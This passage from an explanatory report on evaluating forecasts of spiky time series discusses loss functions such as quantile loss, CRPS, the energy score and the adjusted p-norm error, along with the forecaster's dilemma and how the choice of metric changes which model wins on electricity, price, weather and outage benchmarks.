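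The resulting forecasts showed no visible blurring after ten days, whereas those from an earlier ECMWF model trained on squared error had lost much of their fine detail by then. For most variables above the ground, the new model's scores were 5 to 20 percent better than those of the physical forecasts. But early versions had the opposite fault to GraphCast's. Small-scale variation grew during the forecast until the contour lines on pressure maps became wiggly. The developers fixed this by smoothing the previous map before the network added its predicted changes.

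Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025), in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, explain that the loss hadn't prevented the excess because it scored each point on the map separately, and a single point contains no information about the size of the features around it. They demonstrated this with waves of equal height and random position. Each point had the same distribution of values whatever the wavelength of the forecast waves, so a forecast with the wrong wavelength got the same score as one with the right wavelength.

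Their solution was to split every map into a smoothed version and the remaining detail, score the two parts separately and add the results. In a test on forecasts for every day of 2019, this reduced the excess detail but barely changed the usual scores. One possible reason is that the evaluation followed standard practice and first converted the maps to a grid six times as coarse, which removes the finest detail. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) notes that the same split works with any suitable score.

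### What ECMWF runs in late 2026

ECMWF now runs AI and physical models side by side. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that AIFS Single, which issues one forecast, started on 25 February 2025, and AIFS ENS, which issues many, started on 1 July 2025. Version 2 of both followed on 12 May 2026, when ECMWF also ended its experimental runs of GraphCast and three other outside models. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, the new version produces 51 forecasts four times a day, each reaching 15 days ahead. Its training uses the split into smooth and detailed parts.

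ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), published on 4 December, announced longer-range experimental forecasts, up to six weeks ahead, from a model trained in a similar way.

ECMWF scores its sets of forecasts mainly with the CRPS, alongside the RMSE of their average and a check on whether the forecasts in a set differ by the right amount. It compares the forecasts with its own analyses and with measurements from weather balloons and ground stations. An article in the ECMWF Newsletter reports that AIFS ENS sometimes looked worse than the physical forecasts in the first days when judged against the analyses, but not when judged against the measurements.

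Haiden and Chevallier report that, by these scores, the AI systems' errors are typically 5 to 15 percent lower than those of the physical models for forecasts several days ahead. The AI systems also predict cyclone positions considerably better, but their cyclones are still too weak, and their errors in storm strength are generally larger than the physical model's. Blurring may not be the only cause, since the AI models' grid points are about 31 km apart, compared with 9 km in the physical model.

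Version 2 of AIFS Single produces somewhat less smooth forecasts than version 1 and represents the rising and sinking of tropical air more realistically. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that these improvements did not translate directly into better scores. They conclude that developers who want physically realistic forecasts need to examine the forecasts themselves as well as the scores.

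## How can a forecast be scored when spikes matter?

The right score for a spiky quantity depends on what the user will do with the forecast and how much harm each kind of error does. Some users need one number per time step, while others need a probability for each possible value or a set of complete paths through the coming hours. Each of these types of forecast needs its own kind of score.

### From costs to a forecast

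If an error twice as large does four times the damage, the damage is proportional to the squared error. MSE is then the right score, and the best forecast is the conditional mean, even though it is smooth.

Many costs are lopsided instead. Suppose a supplier must commit to an amount *x* before knowing the demand *Y*. Each unit short costs *c*<sub>s</sub>, and each unit left over costs *c*<sub>e</sub>. Raising *x* by a small amount *d* adds *c*<sub>e</sub>*d* to the cost if demand is at or below *x*, and saves *c*<sub>s</sub>*d* if demand is higher. The expected cost therefore changes by

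$$d \times \left[c_e\,P(Y \le x) - c_s\,P(Y > x)\right]$$

The supplier should keep raising *x* until the bracket reaches zero, which happens where

$$P(Y \le x) = \frac{c_s}{c_s + c_e}$$

If a shortage costs nine times as much as an excess, the best forecast is the 90th percentile of demand, because 9/(9 + 1) = 9/10.

In the running example, the next hour's consumption is 2 kWh with probability 6/8, and 0.1 or 20 kWh with probability 1/8 each. The table gives the expected cost when a kWh of excess costs 1 and a kWh of shortage costs 9.

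| Forecast | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35.21 |
| 2 (median) | 20.49 |
| 4.01 (mean) | 19.98 |
| 20 (90th percentile) | **15.99** |

Seven eighths of the probability lies at or below 2, so the best forecast is 2 as long as a shortage is less than seven times as bad as an excess of the same size. Above that ratio, the best forecast is 20.

The matching score is the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss. For the quantile at level α it is

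$$L_\alpha(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(y-x) & \text{if } y \ge x \\ (1-\alpha)(x-y) & \text{if } y < x \end{cases}$$

At α = 0.9 this is the supplier's cost divided by ten. At α = 0.5 it is half the absolute error.

Over the eight steps of the running example, a forecast of 20 at every step has an average quantile loss of 1.60 at the 90 percent level, compared with 2.05 for forecast B, 2.25 for A and 3.52 for C. A still scores worse than B because both are too low by the same amount at step 5 and A is also too high at step 6, so changing the weight on shortages doesn't remove the double penalty.

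Separate quantiles for each hour are also not enough for a battery owner, who needs to know how likely spikes are to occur together. Suppose each of the next two hours has a 50 percent chance of a 4 kWh spike. If exactly one spike will occur, a battery holding 4 kWh can cover it. If either two spikes or none will occur, the same battery falls short half the time. Each hour's probabilities are identical in the two cases, so the owner needs scenarios, which are possible paths over all the hours.

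### Scoring a distribution

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades all of a forecaster's probabilities for one step at once. Let *F*(*z*) be the predicted probability that the outcome is at most *z*. After the outcome *y* is known, the right answer for each *z* was either 0 or 1, and the CRPS adds up the squared differences:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\right)^2 dz = 2\int_0^1 L_\alpha\left(F^{-1}(\alpha),\,y\right) d\alpha$$

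The symbol **1** equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. In the second form, from *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024), the CRPS is twice the average quantile loss over all levels. The CRPS is in the units of the data, and lower is better. Forecasters get the lowest expected CRPS by reporting the distribution they believe in, a property called propriety.

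The CRPS of a single-number forecast equals its absolute error, so B is again the best of the three, at 2.49. A fourth forecast, which assigns probabilities of 1/8, 6/8 and 1/8 to the values 0.1, 2 and 20 at every step, scores 2.18. It beats all three single-number forecasts even though it includes only how often spikes occur, not when.

The ordinary CRPS gives no special attention to high values. A threshold-weighted version adds a weight *w*(*z*) inside the integral:

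$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(z)\left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\right)^2 dz$$

A common choice sets the weight to 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. The table uses a threshold of 10 kWh.

| Forecast | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| A (spike one step late) | 4.50 | 2.50 |
| B (always 2) | 2.49 | 1.25 |
| C (always 0.1) | 3.91 | 1.25 |
| Always 20 | 15.99 | 8.75 |
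| Same probabilities at every step | **2.18** | **1.09** |

Forecasts B and C have the same weighted score because neither predicts anything above 10 kWh. A weight that rises gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1 would separate them. Forecast A still scores worse than B because the weighted score also compares each time step separately. For a single-number forecast, the score's expected value is still lowest at the median, so the score is useful mainly for comparing distributions.

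### Scoring scenarios

The CRPS scores each step separately, so it doesn't measure how well a forecast captures the relationship between steps. In the two-hour example, suppose one forecaster predicts exactly one spike and another predicts either two or none. If the spike comes in the first hour only, both forecasters have a CRPS of 1 in each hour.

The energy score extends the CRPS to whole paths. If *X* and *X′* are two independent draws from the forecaster's scenarios, and the double bars stand for the ordinary straight-line distance between paths, the score is

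$$\text{ES}(F,y) = E\lVert X - y\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}E\lVert X - X'\rVert$$

In the example, the forecaster who expects one spike gets an energy score of 1.41 and the other gets 2.59. Lower is better, so the right forecaster ranks first. The score works less well on longer paths. Pic and colleagues cite studies in which it responded only weakly to errors in the dependence between steps, and separated forecasts less clearly as the number of steps grew.

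The variogram score was designed for that dependence. It compares the predicted and actual differences between every pair of steps *i* and *j*:

$$\text{VS}(F,y) = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\left(E|X_i - X_j| - |y_i - y_j|\right)^2$$

With a weight of 1, the two forecasters score 0 and 16. The score's weakness is that it depends only on the difference between the two hours, so the better forecaster would still score 0 after adding 100 kWh to both hours in every scenario.

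Pic and colleagues conclude from such gaps that evaluators should use several scores. This is compatible with Kolassa's objection, which is to grading a single number by metrics with different targets. A forecaster who supplies a distribution or a set of scenarios can give the right summary for each score.

### Why not score only the spikes?

If an evaluator drops the quiet hours and scores only the spikes, a forecast that always predicts a spike can get a perfect score. In the running example, only step 5 would be scored, so a forecast of 20 at every step would be perfect.

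*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy when people judge forecasts only after an extreme event. The paper mentions the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. In 2012, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter over the lack of a warning. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

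Lerch and colleagues show the same effect in a simulation. Each outcome follows a normal distribution with variance 2/3 around a mean μ, which varies from case to case with variance 1/3. The perfect forecaster knows μ and predicts it. The unconditional forecaster always predicts 0, the long-run average. The extremist knows μ but predicts μ plus 2.5. They scored all three forecasters first on all 10,000 cases and then only on those with outcomes above 1.64, the highest 5 percent.

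| Forecaster | MAE, all cases | MAE, highest 5% | MSE, all cases | MSE, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | **0.64** | 1.35 | **0.67** | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | **1.16** | 6.96 | **1.61** |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme cases. An outcome in the highest 5 percent is usually there partly because μ was high and partly because of unforeseeable luck. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecaster's average prediction is 0.67, which looks much too low, and the extremist's is 3.17.

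As with MAPE, a weight that depends on the actual value changes which forecast scores best. Scoring only the spikes gives them a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0, so the forecast that scores best is the one that would be right if a spike were certain. The same problem affects forecasts given as distributions. On the highest 5 percent of cases, the extremist's CRPS was 0.79, better than the perfect forecaster's 0.96.

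One remedy is to group cases by forecast instead of by outcome. Outcomes average 1 when the perfect forecaster predicts 1, but they also average 1 when the extremist predicts 3.5, which makes the extremist's bias obvious. For a yes-or-no question such as whether a home will use more than 10 kWh in an hour, an evaluator can take all the hours given a 30 percent chance and check whether usage exceeded 10 kWh in about 30 percent of them.

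Another remedy is to keep every case and use the threshold-weighted CRPS. With the threshold at 1.64, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the unconditional one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. The extremist pays for each false alarm because the quiet cases still count. (In the running example, the forecast of 20 at every step likewise had the worst weighted score.)

The first two scores are very close, however, and weighting doesn't necessarily make the better forecaster easier to identify. In another simulation, Lerch and colleagues compared the correct normal distribution with one that had the same mean and variance but heavier tails. The ordinary logarithmic score uses the probability density that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. When the comparison focused on the far tail, a test based on this score identified the correct distribution much more often than tests based on the weighted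 scores, which discard evidence about the forecaster by giving ordinary cases little weight.

The dilemma is mildest when the quantity is highly predictable, because a good forecaster also gets the extreme cases nearly right. When the quantity is hard to predict, Lerch and colleagues see no obvious way to adapt the usual metrics for single-number forecasts to emphasise extremes.

### Allowing for errors in timing

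The adjusted p-norm error attacks the double penalty directly. Haben and colleagues proposed it in 2014 for household electricity, and it allows the evaluator to rearrange the forecast before scoring it. If *f* is the list of forecast values, *y* the list of actual values and *P* a reordering that moves no value by more than *w* steps, the error is

$$E_p^w = \min_P \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|(Pf)_i - y_i\right|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

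With *w* = 0 this is an ordinary error, equivalent to MAE for *p* = 1 and to RMSE for *p* = 2. The tests on British homes used the 4-norm, which has *p* = 4. Finding the best reordering is a standard assignment problem, which computers solve quickly.

In the running example, with *w* = 1, the evaluator can swap forecast A's values at steps 5 and 6. A then matches the actual series exactly, so its error is zero for any *p*. Forecasts B and C are flat, so reordering their values doesn't change their errors.

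Haben and colleagues illustrate what *w* does with a series of 20 values with one rounded peak. The table gives the 4-norm errors of four forecasts.

| Forecast | *w* = 0 | *w* = 1 | *w* = 2 | *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line at the average | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Peak at nearly the right time | **0.20** | **0.20** | **0.20** | **0.20** |
| Peak somewhat mistimed | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.48 | **0.20** |
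| Peak far from the right time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The somewhat mistimed forecast scores better than the flat line once *w* reaches 1. At *w* = 3 it ties with the best forecast, although its timing is worse. Haben and colleagues therefore also report the average distance that values had to move, which was 0 for the best forecast and 0.6 steps for the mistimed one. For volatile homes they weight each distance by the fourth power of the forecast value, so that moving the peaks counts most. In the running example, this weighted distance is almost one step for forecast A, whose spike came one step late.

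The error can only fall as *w* grows, and some of the fall may come from matching noise. In one volatile home, the error fell considerably, but the forecast values moved about as far as random reassignment within the allowed window would have moved them, so the forecast hadn't really anticipated the peaks. In a home with regular habits, the values moved only a short distance even when the window was several hours wide.

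The best *w* also depends on what the forecast is for. *Permutation-Based Residential Short-term Load Forecasting in the Context of Energy Management Optimization* (2020) simulated energy management in 100 homes, using forecasts based on past days that resembled the current one. It compared several time windows for judging resemblance. Compared with an ordinary distance that allows no shifts, the best window lowered the homes' peak load by over 22.5 percent on average, but no window significantly lowered bills or increased the use of power generated at home.

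A battery on a fixed timetable built from forecast A would discharge at step 6 and miss the actual peak of 20, so an error of zero overstates A's value to that user. The adjusted error suits a battery that charges well in advance and then discharges whenever consumption rises. Even then, a late forecast is worse than an early one, because the battery may not be full when the peak arrives. The adjusted error treats the two alike, and Haben and colleagues suggest that penalising lateness more heavily might be better. Meyer and colleagues use the measure with *p* = 4 and a window of one hour, alongside MAE and MSE.

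Dynamic time warping is an older technique, known from speech recognition, that stretches and compresses series instead of reordering them. It pairs every forecast value with at least one actual value, moving forwards through both series and never back. The distance is the lowest total error over all such pairings:

$$\text{DTW}(f,y) = \min_{\text{pairings}} \sum_{(i,j)} |f_i - y_j|$$

Forecast A again has a distance of zero, and B has 19.9. But one actual value can pair with several forecast values, so repeating a peak adds nothing to the distance. A forecast of 20 kWh at steps 5, 6 and 7 would also have a distance of zero, although it predicts three hours of heavy use instead of one. The adjusted error would penalize the two extra spikes.

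Haben and colleagues object to this, and also to the way time warping keeps peaks in a fixed order. If a household usually cooks and then runs the washing machine, but reverses the order one evening, time warping can't swap the two peaks. Time warping may be the better choice for a machine that always goes through the same cycle, because the order matters more there.

### Counting spikes in a neighbourhood

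Forecasters of rain often care whether heavy rain falls somewhere near a place, not whether it falls in one exact square of the map. The fractions skill score (FSS) works on this principle, and it applies to time as well as to maps. The evaluator marks each step as an event or not, depending on whether the value exceeds a threshold, and then calculates the fraction of events in a window around each step. If *f<sub>i</sub>* and *x<sub>i</sub>* are the forecast and actual fractions, the score is

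$$\text{FSS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (f_i - x_i)^2}{\sum_i f_i^2 + \sum_i x_i^2}$$

A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is the worst. With a threshold of 10 kWh and a window of three steps, forecast A scores 0.67. Forecasts B and C predict no events and score 0. Without a window, A would also score 0.

The window doesn't entirely remove the preference for smooth forecasts. In *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error*, Antonio (2026) wrote the FSS in terms of the mean, standard deviation and correlation of the fractions, then asked which forecast would score best if only one of these could change.

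The best-scoring forecast usually has fractions that vary less than the real ones. Suppose the forecast and actual fractions have a correlation of 0.5, and the actual fractions have a standard deviation equal to their mean. Antonio's formula then gives the best score to a forecast whose fractions vary 65 percent as much as the real ones, while squared error is lowest at 50 percent. That forecast scores 0.77, only slightly better than the 0.75 for one that varies as much as the real fractions. This bias towards less variable forecasts is weakest for small windows and highly variable data, and approaches that of squared error for large windows.

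Antonio also found that the FSS can favour forecasts with too many events. In the running example, a forecast with spikes at steps 4 and 6 predicts twice as many spikes as occurred and puts both at the wrong step, but its FSS is 0.73, higher than A's 0.67. The two false spikes lie on either side of the real one, so together their windows overlap more with the real spike's window than A's does.

His remedy is to define events by percentile, for example as the highest 5 percent of each series' own values. The forecast then always contains as many events as the observations. But the score no longer detects spikes of the wrong size, because halving every forecast value would leave the events in the same places. Percentiles also don't work for events that are yes or no by nature, such as a power cut. For these, Antonio recommends the Brier divergence skill score, which compares the squared error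 of the fractions with that of a fixed reference forecast. This score doesn't reward forecasting too many events, but it favours smooth forecasts more strongly.

### Grading size, timing and shape separately

A grid operator often needs to know only how high the day's peak will be and when it will come. The BigDEAL Challenge, an electricity forecasting contest held in late 2022, scored forecasts of the peak's height and timing separately. *Electricity Load and Peak Forecasting* (Rubattu, Maroni and Corani, 2023) describes the scores.

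- **Magnitude** was the MAPE of the daily peaks.
- **Timing** was a penalty based on how many hours the predicted peak was from the real one. One hour cost 1 point, two to four hours cost 2 points per hour, and five hours or more cost 10 points.
- **Shape** compared the five hours around the actual peak after dividing each day's forecast and actual values by their own maximum.

If *T* is the hour of the actual peak, the shape score for one day is

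$$S = \sum_{t=T-2}^{T+2}\left|\frac{y_t}{\max y} - \frac{\hat{y}_t}{\max \hat{y}}\right|$$

If we treat the running example as a short day, forecast A has a magnitude error of 0 percent, a timing penalty of 1 and a shape error of 1.80. Forecasts B and C have magnitude errors of 90 and 99.5 percent, and both have a shape error of about 3.70. Because B and C are flat, neither has a peak hour, so the organisers of such a contest need a rule for ties.

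Teams submitted the daily peaks and their hours separately from the hourly forecasts, so they didn't have to choose between minimizing hourly error and predicting the peak's height. If a spike of height *h* is certain to come but its hour is uncertain, the hourly forecast with the lowest squared error is a low hump, while the right forecast of the day's peak is *h*.

The timing penalty also changes which hour a forecaster should name. Suppose the peak is equally likely to come at 8 a.m. or 6 p.m. The qualifying round used a plain average of the error in hours, under which forecasts of 8 a.m., 1 p.m. and 6 p.m. do equally well, because each is off by five hours on average. Under the final's penalty, a forecast of 1 p.m. receives 10 penalty points every day, while a forecast of 8 a.m. or 6 p.m. receives an average of 5.

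Each of the three scores has a weakness. Rubattu and colleagues criticise using MAPE for magnitude because it is biased against high forecasts and unstable near zero. The daily peaks of a whole distribution company are far from zero, so the bias is the more serious problem here. The shape score still has a double penalty, which accounts for all of A's 1.80. It also ignores overall size, so B and C get the same result. One peak per day poorly describes a home with two short spikes, or a warehouse that sells nothing all week.

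Pic and colleagues describe a more general way to do this with scenarios. The evaluator computes the quantity of interest, such as the day's maximum, in every scenario and in the actual series, then applies a proper score to the results, which gives another proper score. Suppose two forecasters both give a one-in-eight chance of a 20 kWh spike in each of eight hours. One treats the hours as independent, so (7/8)<sup>8</sup>, or 34 percent, of the scenarios have no spike. The other puts exactly one spike in every scenario. If the day's maximum is 20 kWh, the CRPS for the maximum is 2.13 for the first forecaster and 0 for the second, although their hourly probabilities were the same.

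### Choosing among models that nearly tie

The scores above replace or supplement MSE. Green and colleagues, who keep it as the main criterion, turn their preference for realistic spread among near-ties into a rule with three steps:

1. Find the model with the lowest MSE on data set aside for model selection.
2. Keep every model whose MSE is within a chosen margin of the lowest, such as 5 percent.
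3. Among these, choose the model whose forecasts best match the spread of the actual values, measured by the Wasserstein distance.

The margin should depend on how much accuracy matters to the user. It should be close to zero if small differences in MSE cost money, but can be wider if the forecasts are for planning or stress tests, where a realistic range of values matters more. For models that predict distributions, Green and colleagues would also check that the predicted ranges contain the outcome as often as they should and aren't needlessly wide.

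The Wasserstein distance ignores order, so a shuffled copy of the actual values would pass the check in step 3. Green and colleagues confirmed this on simulated data, where a shuffled series was about as close to the original as an unshuffled one. The MSE margin gives some protection, because a shuffled forecast would usually have a high MSE and be eliminated in step 2.

That protection also excludes forecasts like A, whose MSE is 98 percent higher than B's. The rule can prevent an evaluator from choosing the flattest of several similar models, but it still excludes a forecast whose spikes are the right size at the wrong time. Someone who wants spikes near the right hour could use the adjusted error in step 3 instead, and would probably need a wider margin.

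### Should benchmarks move beyond MSE and MAE?

Researchers usually compare long-horizon forecasting models on a few standard datasets, at horizons of 96 to 720 steps, and rank them by average MSE and MAE. In *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026) argue that lowering these averages has become the goal of the research, and they question what a model improves when it reduces MSE by 0.003.

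They would judge a forecast by its closeness to the actual values, its preservation of structure such as trends and seasonal patterns, and its usefulness for the decision at hand. They would also look at the errors in each forecast period separately, because a single average can hide that a model does well in calm periods and badly after a sudden change. They would keep the averages, but they offer no formula for combining the three criteria and don't test whether the new rankings would serve users better.

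Green and colleagues are more conservative, writing that their results "do not argue against MSE" and that accuracy at each step is often what matters most in operation. The two papers agree that a small lead in MSE is weak evidence, but they differ on spikes. Green and colleagues want to break near-ties in favour of forecasts that vary as much as reality. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto think smoothing over a few isolated outliers may be right if the user wants the underlying pattern. They compare this with the moving averages that some traders use to follow trends, which aren't meant to predict each day's price.

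Their view of outliers is reasonable when the spike is a sensor fault or an event that will never recur, but it is a weaker argument against MSE than they suggest. They point out that smoothing over an outlier raises the error compared with matching it. If nobody could have predicted the outlier, though, no real forecast would have matched it, and MSE already favours the smooth one. Their argument is stronger for outliers that a model could have predicted but that its user doesn't care about.

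They also suggest that a large error in a period with sudden shifts or extreme values may reflect the period more than the model. Those periods matter most to someone who runs a power grid. Leaving them out after seeing the results would also select cases by outcome, which is the forecaster's dilemma in reverse, and would reward models that never predict a spike. An evaluator who wants to exclude faults can avoid this by identifying them from independent evidence, such as a maintenance log, before looking at any forecasts.

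## Does changing the metric change which model wins?

MAE, squared error and MAPE can each favour a different forecast, but changing the metric doesn't necessarily change which model wins a real comparison, because one model may be so much better than its rivals that it wins on all three. On spiky data, though, the model with the lowest MAE often doesn't have the lowest squared error.

### How often the winner changes

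Meyer and colleagues compared 14 methods in their household electricity benchmark, and discarded MAPE because of near-zero readings. Eight of the methods were foundation models, large networks that learn from many kinds of series and then forecast a new one without further training. Four were transformers that the team trained on the household data, and two were simple baselines. The team rescaled each home's readings to a standard deviation of 1, forecast up to a week ahead, and averaged the scores over homes.

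| Homes | Lowest MAE | Lowest MSE | Lowest adjusted p-norm error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh area (254) | TimesFM 2.0 | PatchTST | PatchTST |
| Lower Saxony (34) | Chronos-Bolt | Time-MoE | Time-MoE |
| Loughborough area (20) | Chronos-Bolt | Sundial | Time-MoE |
| Southern Germany (6) | Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM | Time-MoE | Time-MoE |

No model had both the lowest MAE and the lowest MSE in any of the four datasets. In Lower Saxony, Chronos-Bolt had an MAE of 0.490, while Time-MoE came seventh with 0.533. But Time-MoE had the lower MSE (0.892 against 0.931) and the lower adjusted p-norm error (1.958 against 2.019). This would happen if Time-MoE's forecasts were closer to the mean (0.34 kWh per hour in these homes) and Chronos-Bolt's were closer to the median (0.23 kWh per hour). Meyer and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

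Even when the winner changes with the metric, one model can be close to the best on both. Sundial, another foundation model, came within 2 percent of the best MAE in Lower Saxony and within 0.3 percent of the best MSE, so someone who looked at both scores could have chosen it with little loss of accuracy on either.

The Australian price study, *Deep Time-Series Models Meet Volatility*, compared nine models on half-hourly prices from the first half of 2025. It covered five regions and forecasts for the next 24 and 48 hours, for ten comparisons in total. In seven of them, different models had the lowest MAE and the lowest RMSE. All nine models were trained with squared error, so differences in training loss can't explain this.

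The most extreme case is the 24-hour forecast for Tasmania. DLinear, a simple linear model, had the highest MAE of the nine models and the lowest RMSE. Choosing it over Mamba, which had the lowest MAE, would have raised the MAE by 17 percent (from 46.1 to 53.8 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour) and lowered the RMSE by 0.6 percent. All nine RMSEs were within about 1 percent of each other. The researchers trained each model five times, but their table doesn't show how much the runs differed, so DLinear's lead in RMSE may be chance. Under Green and colleagues' rule for nearly tied models, all nine would be close enough in MSE to choose between them by how realistic their spread is.

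The RMSEs are so similar because they depend almost entirely on a few extreme prices. Over the two and a half years of data, half-hourly prices ranged from about −950 to 17,500 dollars. On the highest and lowest 5 percent of prices, the TimeXer model had an MAE of 330 dollars and an RMSE of 1,368. These prices produced about 45 percent of its total absolute error but nearly all of its squared error. The other models had similarly large errors on the same prices, so their RMSEs were similar even though the models differed more on ordinary half-hours.

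### Does a timing allowance favour spikier forecasts?

The adjusted p-norm error does not always favour models that try to predict peaks, even though it lets the evaluator move forecast values by up to an hour in the household benchmark. In the Edinburgh data, a baseline that forecast each hour as the average of the same hour on the preceding days had a higher MAE than the foundation model Chronos (0.609 against 0.537) but a lower adjusted error (2.128 against 2.194).

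In the Loughborough data, a forecast that just repeated the last observed value beat Chronos on the adjusted error, 2.060 to 2.105. On MAE, it ranked 12th of 14, with 0.733 against 0.576 for Chronos.

One likely reason is that the allowance is small. If a model predicts a peak two hours late, the evaluator can't move it far enough, and both errors count. The models also had trouble predicting these homes at all. A constant forecast at a home's own average would have an MSE of roughly 1 after the rescaling, and 9 of the 11 methods in the Edinburgh data scored above that. (Meyer and colleagues left out three foundation models there because their training data included those homes.)

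Meyer and colleagues suggest that Time-MoE and Sundial do well on the adjusted error because they predict peaks more often, sometimes an hour early or late. But both models also do well on MSE, which makes no allowance for timing errors. Their scores are equally consistent with forecasts that stay closer to the mean and so avoid very large errors.

Meyer and colleagues also note that the foundation models' lead over the baseline average is smallest on the adjusted error, and conclude that most of these models predict too cautiously to be suitable for peaks. That may be true, but the size of the lead is weak evidence for it, because the adjusted error takes a fourth root, which shrinks percentage differences. In Lower Saxony, Time-MoE's adjusted error was about 5 percent lower than the baseline's, while its MSE was 19 percent lower. Raising the adjusted errors to the fourth power turns the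 5 percent gap into one of about 20 percent.

### Scoring only the spikes

Some evaluations score extreme values separately, which can also change the winner. Averaged over the five Australian regions, TimeXer ranked fifth on MAE for the next 24 hours. On the highest and lowest 5 percent of prices it ranked first, with an error of 330 dollars against 337 for the runner-up.

The forecaster's dilemma applies to such scores, but TimeXer probably didn't win by predicting extremes all the time. Its MAE over all prices was only 4 percent above the best, and its overall RMSE was within 0.1 percent of the best. A model that constantly predicted extremes would have done much worse on both.

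The metric also affects which hours appear hardest to forecast. In Queensland, MAE and RMSE were highest between 16:00 and 20:30, when solar output fades and prices jump. Symmetric MAPE was highest between 07:00 and 16:00, when more than 40 percent of prices in some half-hours were negative. A team that used only symmetric MAPE might focus on improving midday forecasts and neglect the evening, when dollar errors are largest.

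In their GPU power study, AlShaikh Saleh and colleagues examined sudden drops in power, which can occur when a GPU automatically cuts its power to protect itself. They counted falls of more than 15 percent as such events. They added heat-flow equations to DLinear's training loss, along with a penalty for predicting rising power when the processors were already near full use. They report that this lowered RMSE during the drops by 3.92 percent on average, but MAE by only 0.15 percent. They attribute the difference to MAE being less sensitive to the large errors that occur during sudden changes.

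The detailed results are less favourable. AlShaikh Saleh and colleagues list 20 settings, combining four lengths of history with five forecast horizons. Averaged over all 20, the physics-based version's RMSE is 0.3 percent higher than plain DLinear's, and its MAE is 1.5 percent higher. In one of the four settings that look only five minutes ahead, its RMSE is 59 percent higher. Without those four settings, its RMSE is 3.7 percent lower on average and its MAE is about the same, close to the reported figures.

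In the detailed results, the winner still depends on the metric in some settings. The physics-based version has the lower RMSE in 14 of the 20 settings but the lower MAE in only 8, and it wins on RMSE in all six settings where the winners differ. These scores, too, cover only cases selected by outcome, but the results for the whole test period show no sign that the model achieved them by raising false alarms. Over that period, its MAE was the same as DLinear's or at most 0.2 percent higher, and its MSE was 0.6 to 1 percent lower.

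### The test period can matter more than the metric

Yim (2025), in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models for Forecasting*, studied seven years of monthly outage counts for machine-learning services with billions of users. Yim compared one-month-ahead forecasts from the foundation model TimesFM with those from an autoregressive model, a moving average and a method that repeats the previous month's count.

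The winner depended on the period, not on whether the metric was MAE or RMSE. Over the last six years, TimesFM came first on both metrics, with an MAE 1.3 percent lower than that of a six-month moving average and an RMSE 6.4 percent lower. Over the last two years alone, moving averages came first on both, with an MAE 13 percent lower than TimesFM's and an RMSE 8 percent lower.

According to Yim, TimesFM did better in early years with large swings, and the moving average did better in the calmer final years. A moving average is too smooth to fully follow a spike lasting only a month or two, but the final years had few large spikes.

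The metric mattered more when Yim split the outages by cause, which left many months with a count of zero. For two of the eight causes, Yim reports that TimesFM had the lower MAE over the last two years but a moving average had the lower RMSE. If each method uses its best listed history length for each metric, the winner depends on the metric for five causes. For outages related to client devices, TimesFM's MAE was 10 percent lower than the moving average's, but its RMSE was 15 percent higher.

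These results rest on only 24 monthly values per cause, so some of the reversals may be chance. Some moving averages had zero error for outages of the services' front end, but only because there were no such outages in those two years.

### The case that the metric matters little

The best evidence that the choice of metric has little effect on rankings is *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, a large study in the *Journal of the Operational Research Society*. It found that switching error measures changed the average rankings of forecasting methods only slightly, especially when the measures were of the same kind, such as two percentage errors or two scaled errors.

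Results averaged over many series deserve a lot of weight because they are much more stable than a comparison based on six homes or 24 months, where the ranking can easily reverse by chance. Someone choosing a general-purpose method for a large collection of ordinary series can probably use any sensible metric.

However, some of this agreement follows from arithmetic alone. If two measures differ only in the fixed number that divides each series' MAE, they must rank the models the same way on every series, and so give the same average ranks.

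Average ranks can also stay almost the same when the best method changes for every spiky series. Suppose a company has 1,000 products, of which 100 sell only occasionally. Method P beats method Q on the other 900 under both MAE and MSE. On the 100 occasional sellers, P wins under MAE and Q wins under MSE. P's average rank is then 1.0 under MAE and 1.1 under MSE, so P comes first both times. Yet if the company cares about squared error, it should use Q for all 100 occasional sellers. Because P wins on every product under MAE, the overall order would flip only if Q won on more than half of them under MSE.

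Ranks also don't reflect the size of the errors. In the household benchmark, Meyer and colleagues found that TimesFM 2.0 often had one of the best average ranks, but its errors on certain homes were large enough to put it at a slight disadvantage on average MAE.

Changing the metric doesn't always change the winner for electricity prices either. *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (Pan and Ezzat, 2026) compared 22 methods on hourly day-ahead prices from 2025. The best six ranked in the same order on MAE and RMSE. The winner was the average of two forecasts, one from a foundation model and one from a model designed for electricity prices. It also had the lowest errors both during price spikes and outside them.

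The order changed among the models ranked seventh to 12th on MAE, which were almost tied, with MAEs between 4.94 and 5.02. The seventh-placed model fell to tenth on RMSE, and the 11th rose to eighth.

### What would reconcile the findings?

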